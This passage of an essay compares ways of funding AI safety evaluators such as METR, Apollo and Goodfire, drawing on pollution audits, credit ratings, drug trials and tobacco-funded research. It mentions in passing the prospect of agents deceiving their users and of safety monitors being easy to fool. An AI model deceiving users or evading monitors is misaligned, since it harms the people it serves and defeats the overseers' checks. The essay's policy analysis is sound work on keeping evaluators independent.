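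Under AEF-1, the evaluator could truthfully answer that no analyst was also working for the developer. The developer doesn't control the evaluator, and none of the developer's rivals owns a share in the evaluator. Only the general disclosure duty would require the evaluator to mention the offer, and perhaps the foundation's shares.

A paper in PNAS would name the foundation as a funder, and the analyst's offer would fall within the 48 months, but readers would still not learn about the $3 billion.

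| Rule | The analyst's job offer | The foundation's shares |
|---|---|---|
| METR's policy | Staff must consider it, and disclose it unless they mitigate it | The staff test doesn't cover them |
| AEF-1 | The question on jobs misses it, but the general duty covers it | The specific questions miss them, and the general duty may cover them |
| PNAS | It falls inside the 48 months, if the author counts an offer as an interest | Readers learn the foundation's name only |

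The evaluator could fill every gap in the table with two sentences: "One of our five analysts received a job offer from the company in week five and stopped working on the assessment that day. A foundation that provides 40% of our income owns about $3 billion of the company's shares." The first would reassure most readers because it describes what the evaluator did about the offer. The second would leave them uneasy because the evaluator can't make the foundation sell its shares or easily replace 40% of its income.

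### Goodfire as a test

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, is a harder case than the invented one because it has ties to both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 as part of a $50 million funding round, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company. Goodfire is also using its software platform to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

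AEF-1 permits Anthropic's investment in Goodfire. Section 2.2 covers control by the company under assessment, which is OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, section 2.4(3) would require Goodfire only to disclose it. PNAS's 48-month disclosure window would cover the investment until April 2029, even if Anthropic had sold its shares.

The amount probably matters very little to Anthropic. Even if it had supplied the whole $50 million, that would be less than 0.01% of its value when its shares began trading. Anthropic would gain more from influencing Goodfire's findings or learning about OpenAI's models, so readers need to know whether it has a board seat, voting rights or access to information. AEF-1's question about shareholdings wouldn't necessarily reveal this.

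OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire deserves more attention than Anthropic's stake. Like a job offer to the whole company, a possible $5 billion sale gives the founders and investors a strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Anthropic would profit from the sale too if it still owns shares. Neither section 2.2 nor the question about simultaneous employment covers a possible future purchase.

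Goodfire's refusal of OpenAI's offer is some evidence of its motives. Mowshowitz says it reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise, and it gave up far more than METR does by refusing fees. But a company that refuses one offer can still accept a higher one later.

Under METR's test, a reasonable outsider would probably trust Goodfire's published findings about OpenAI less after learning of Anthropic's stake in Goodfire and OpenAI's business with it. The stake might make Goodfire harsher and the business might make it gentler, but that wouldn't restore trust, because outsiders couldn't tell which effect was larger.

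The heart associations' rule fits this case best. Under it, Goodfire could study OpenAI's models and share its findings, but it would have no vote on whether the models were safe. OpenAI's arrangement is close to this, since the findings are mainly for its own researchers. The open letter's condition on other business would be harder for Goodfire to meet, because its assessment is itself a service to OpenAI's training team. If Goodfire later assessed a model it had helped debug, it would be checking its own work. OpenAI could avoid most of these objections by calling Goodfire a research contractor instead of listing it as an assessor beside METR, Apollo and Transluce.

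## Other ways to pay evaluators, and how they have worked

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, so some reformers want to change who pays evaluators or who chooses them. Other industries have tried most of the alternatives to donor funding, and researchers have measured how well some of them worked.

### The examined company pays

The company being examined usually hires and pays the examiner. Financial audits work this way, and so did pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which provide the best evidence on how the arrangement affects findings.

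In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered the plants most likely to pollute to submit an audit every year. At many of them, a private firm measured air and water pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Although each plant chose and paid its own auditor, the scheme had safeguards that AI reformers would recognise. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

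Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly chose about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions for four changes. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, which the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges', ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

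The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges checked some of those plants too, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Of the auditors' particle readings, 73% were just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was less than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors probably did not take them.

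The four changes made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement came from the arrangement and not from recruiting more honest auditors. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors in the new system still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

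The plants then cut their pollution by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power unless pollution was far above the limit. Honest findings changed behaviour where a regulator was likely to act on them, which is not the case for most of METR's findings.

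The experiment can't show how much the pooled payment contributed, because the researchers introduced it together with random assignment and repeat readings. They thought a pool alone would achieve little, since plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They also thought auditors would pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also warned that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors if the arrangement lasted more than two years.

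The regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and implemented them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped pay for the study. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can influence the choice, and each plant pays a fixed price. The audited companies still provide the money, but a plant can't use it to reward a particular auditor.

METR's refusal of company money matches only one of the four parts of this system. Developers still choose METR, nobody routinely repeats its tests, and its staff earn no bonus for accuracy. If the economists are right that a pool alone achieves little, refusing fees should also achieve little for an evaluator with no reputation to lose.

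AI evaluation would also be harder to reform in this way. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working on the plants in the experiment's first year, while only a handful of groups can study whether a developer might lose control of its models. The colleges could measure the same chimney again, and a second team can likewise repeat a benchmark or an attack on a monitoring system, but two honest teams may disagree about whether a risk is "very low". The economists suggested assignments of more than a year for auditors who need a long time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit AI evaluators, who spend much of a short engagement learning how the developer works.

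Credit ratings show a milder distortion. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared both agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched, then rose to match them. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

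*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies that charged investors, which suggests that their higher ratings were better informed. An agency working for the issuer may learn more about it, much as METR learned more about Anthropic from inside its offices than it could have from a released model. Working closely with a company can both improve an examiner's information and bias its judgement, and these two studies reach different conclusions about which effect was larger.

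Drug companies often sponsor trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies with others. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

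The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard checks of method, and sponsored studies more often did well on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is receiving which treatment. But the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies. A reader who checked only the methods would have missed the problem, but comparing the conclusions with the data would have revealed some of it. Readers cannot make that comparison for METR's November report on Anthropic, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

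Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs they already expect to work, which would raise their success rate without any bias. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on efficacy and low on conclusions. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also found that results favoured the sponsor more often when industry was the only funder (92% of trials) than when it shared the funding (80%). Results favoured the sponsor in 93% of trials where only the company's own analysts handled the data and in 87% of the others, a smaller difference that could be chance. A second funder may therefore help more than an independent statistician, though other funders may also choose different kinds of trials.

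### The company pays through a charity

Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro cigarettes, paid for research through a charity. In September 2017 it launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years. The foundation made grants for research on ending smoking and said its bylaws stopped tobacco companies from influencing how it spent the money.

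In *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'*, van der Eijk, Bero and Malone (2019) analysed the foundation's bylaws, certificate of incorporation and agreement with the company, and found multiple loopholes, particularly on conflicts of interest. (Lisa Bero also worked on the Cochrane review.) They also objected that the company had negotiated privately with the foundation's future president, which settled the foundation's purpose and leader before any rule on independence could apply.

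The company soon cut its payments. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a page by critics of the industry that draws on the foundation's tax returns, gives $45 million for 2020, $40 million for 2021 and $17.5 million for 2022. The foundation lost more than three quarters of its yearly income within five years, despite starting with a 12-year funding promise. The cuts show that a funding commitment can guarantee little, though they don't show that the company was punishing the foundation for a finding. METR's $71 million also consists of commitments, but they come from several donors who are unlikely to withdraw together.

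In September 2020 the foundation published a revised agreement. In the original, the foundation had promised that its work would be free from influence by the company and other donors. The revised wording was "free from improper influence". The new agreement also stated that the foundation could exchange information with the company.

*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) followed the foundation for four years and found marked similarities to earlier attempts by companies to influence science, including producing research and opinion that suited the tobacco industry. The foundation also struggled to find partners. BRAC, a large charity in Bangladesh, returned its grant. A journal withdrew a planned special issue in 2019 after its managing editors learned where the foundation's money came from.

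In 2023 Philip Morris ended the agreement with a final payment of $122.5 million, equal to seven years of funding at the 2022 rate. In May 2024 the foundation became Global Action to End Smoking and said it would not take money from companies that sell tobacco or non-medicinal nicotine. Its new chief executive, Cliff Douglas, had worked on tobacco control for the American Cancer Society. "Any scepticism around our independence can be laid to rest," he said, according to Asian Trader's *Formerly Philip Morris-backed foundation severs ties with nicotine industry*.

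Douglas had a point, because the company could no longer threaten to withhold the next payment, but few of the critics accepted his argument. Tess Legg of the University of Bath noted in an updated post, *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's rebrand is imminent* (2023), that the renamed charity still depended entirely on Philip Morris money. WHO's *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024) repeated the organisation's refusal to work with the charity and urged governments to refuse too. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Grantees*, the same pool of money was still funding grants awarded under the old name in 2026.

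Nearly all of these critics campaign against the tobacco industry and would distrust anything it paid for. But the tax figures and the reworded agreement don't depend on the critics' opinions, and they show that routing the money through a charity did not remove the company's influence over the budget.

Bak-Coleman's imaginary "Carboniferous Giving", a charity that funds oil safety inspectors with oil money, resembles this foundation much more than it resembles Coefficient Giving. Philip Morris created the foundation, was its only funder and sold the products it studied, so it would have kept all of any gain a favourable report brought to its business. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation owns less than 1% of Anthropic and doesn't run it, so it would get very little of any gain from a favourable report.

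The two cases are more alike in the power the funder has over the recipient. Either funder can decide which organisations get started and can stop paying them. Apollo's early grants gave Open Philanthropy that power, while METR has enough donors that no single one appears to have it. There is also no evidence so far that shareholders who give money to METR have negotiated its purpose or picked its leaders.

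The planned Anthropic Public Benefit Fund may soon provide a much closer parallel. If it paid groups that assess Anthropic, the company would be financing its own evaluators through a body named after it. The tobacco case suggests that an irrevocable gift would be safer than yearly payments, but that it would do little for the recipient's reputation unless the recipient had already earned a good one.

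### Customers and investors pay

Apollo Research looked for money from sources other than charity and developers' testing budgets. It became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, citing growing demand for its work. It also argued that safety research and tools were "drastically behind" what frontier systems required, and that an organisation large enough to catch up would be easier to build as a company. It expects frontier AI safety to become a large market and wants to shape that market.

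Apollo raised a seed round, a start-up's first substantial investment, to pay for its products. The venture capital firm 50Y led the round, and the other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors offered more than Apollo wanted to take.

Apollo also adopted safeguards to keep it focused on its mission. It reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. They hold one of the board's three votes now and will hold two when it has six seats. They can object and make a dispute public, but the other directors can outvote them. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who left in 2024 because he doubted the company would act responsibly. He is also well known for predicting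 that superhuman AI could come soon and go badly. He is a good choice to protect Apollo's mission, but his appointment won't reassure anyone who thinks the mission itself biases the results.

The change also raised the worry that investors were getting something charitable donors had paid for. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to move into the company, then bought it from the nonprofit at that value. The nonprofit will spend what it has left on its original purposes, for example by supporting other work on evaluations. Apollo says it had been open with its donors about a possible change since 2023. These steps address the worry, though outsiders would need to see the valuation to check the price.

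Apollo is offering its monitoring tools first to companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", which include the developers whose models it tests. If OpenAI bought the tools, Apollo would be assessing one of its own customers, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. Apollo's separate product team would not satisfy the open letter's condition on other business with the developer, because the product and evaluation teams belong to one company with the same shareholders.

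Apollo's findings can also affect its sales to everyone else. Customers would have more reason to buy its monitoring tool if Apollo found that agents deceive their users, and less reason if it found that monitors are easy to fool. Apollo therefore has a commercial reason to find dangers that its product can handle. Its investors will eventually want to sell their shares, perhaps to a frontier developer. This is a realistic prospect, since OpenAI was reportedly interested in buying Goodfire.

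But product sales could make Apollo more independent than grants did. A company with 200 customers can risk annoying one of them more easily than a nonprofit can risk annoying one of its two large donors. Customers would also notice if a monitoring tool didn't work, whereas a donor may never learn whether a risk assessment was right.

Credit ratings again offer some evidence on what customers want. S&P gave lower ratings when investors paid, which suggests that paying customers preferred caution. But Fazeli (2020), an unpublished draft, found that Egan-Jones, which also charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so they gain when a high-interest bond is rated well. The draft covers only one agency, but the reasoning applies easily to AI evaluation. An insurer that will have to pay for an AI system's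 mistakes wants an accurate test, while a hospital that needs a certificate before it can use the system wants the system to pass.

Customers also won't pay for all of evaluators' work. A bank may buy a test of how well a model reads contracts, because the bank benefits from it. Few businesses will commission an assessment of whether Anthropic could lose control of its models, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. Customers are also unlikely to buy the governance work and research that Apollo still relies on donors to fund.

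### Governments pay, or developers pay into a pool

Governments can fund work that benefits everyone by taxing even people who would rather not contribute. They also have no sales to protect, although a government that wants its own country's developers to win may dislike a finding that slows them down. Britain's AI Security Institute has a yearly budget larger than METR's $71 million in commitments. But a government-funded tester depends heavily on politics. The White House quickly removed the director of the American testing centre, while no donor is known to have forced out anyone at METR.

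A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry. In the usual proposal for AI, developers would pay into a pool that a neutral body would use to hire and assign evaluators. Anthropic has backed pooled or government funding for the long run.

Developers already run a small voluntary fund. The Frontier Model Forum announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It gives grants to independent researchers, including for work on evaluating models. Another nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, administered it at first. The philanthropists included Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and the Packard Foundation, who have all also supported METR directly or through their own grantmaking bodies, so donors and developers sometimes fund the same field together.

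Pooling stops a grantee from depending on one developer, but it doesn't protect against interests that all the developers share, such as an interest in weak standards. The AI Safety Fund also lacks the other features of the Gujarat system, since companies can stop contributing and the fund doesn't assign evaluators to them. Based on METR's estimate of its own costs, the fund's first $10 million would pay for four lines of work for about six months.

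American drug regulation has used compulsory fees on a much larger scale. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply for approval, and the FDA uses the money to employ reviewers. A company can't choose its reviewer or withhold the fee after an unfavorable decision, so no single company can use the fee to put pressure on a reviewer. But the companies together can influence how reviewers work, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand. Those terms include targets for how fast the FDA reviews applications.

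Published designs for auditing AI differ mainly in who chooses the examiner. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to buy services from one of them. California's SB 813 would have created a similar but voluntary system, in which the attorney general could approve private certifiers. Competition might lead licensed regulators to find cheaper and better methods, but Gujarat's licensed auditors competed by selling cheap and favourable reports. A licence protects the public only if the government checks the licensed firms' work often enough to catch false reports, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

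The independent clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists has called for could borrow much of the Gujarat design. It could collect the levy, set fees in advance, assign an evaluator for several years, and pay a second team to repeat part of the work. Four lines of work at METR's estimate of $5 million each would cost each of five developers $4 million a year, a small amount for these companies.

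A levy would solve only part of the problem. If only three groups are qualified to assess a risk and one has a conflict of interest, a random draw has just two to choose from. The levy would also achieve little unless a law required developers to give the assigned evaluator access. Analysts could still hope for a job at the company they are assessing, which could bias their findings.

The neutral body would be open to political pressure, because someone has to appoint its board and approve its list of evaluators. A government that disliked METR's links to effective altruism could leave it off the list without giving a reason. METR would also have to decide whether money collected from developers by law counts as money from developers. It already accepts government contracts, and a levy that developers had no say in would not conflict with its reasons for refusing fees.

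The ratings in the table are rough because no study has compared all these payment models in one industry. "Scale" means how much work the money could plausibly support.

| Who pays | Payer's interest in the finding | Who selects the evaluator | Scale | Exposure to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The examined company | High: it wants a good result | The company | High | Low |
| The company, through a charity | High: the charity only hides it | The charity, whose leaders the company may have picked | High while the company keeps paying | Low |
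| Donors | Low in money, higher in beliefs | Donors decide which evaluators exist, and developers decide which get access | Medium: tens of millions of dollars for METR | Medium: critics can attack the donors |
| Customers and investors | Mixed: some need accuracy and some need a pass | Customers, while developers control access to unreleased models | High for products, low for catastrophic risks | Low |
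| Government | Low in sales, higher in politics | Officials | Medium: about $10 million a year in the United States and $80 million in Britain | High |
| A levy on developers | Medium: companies share an interest in leniency but can't reward one evaluator | A neutral body | High if the law makes it compulsory | Medium to high, depending on who appoints the body |
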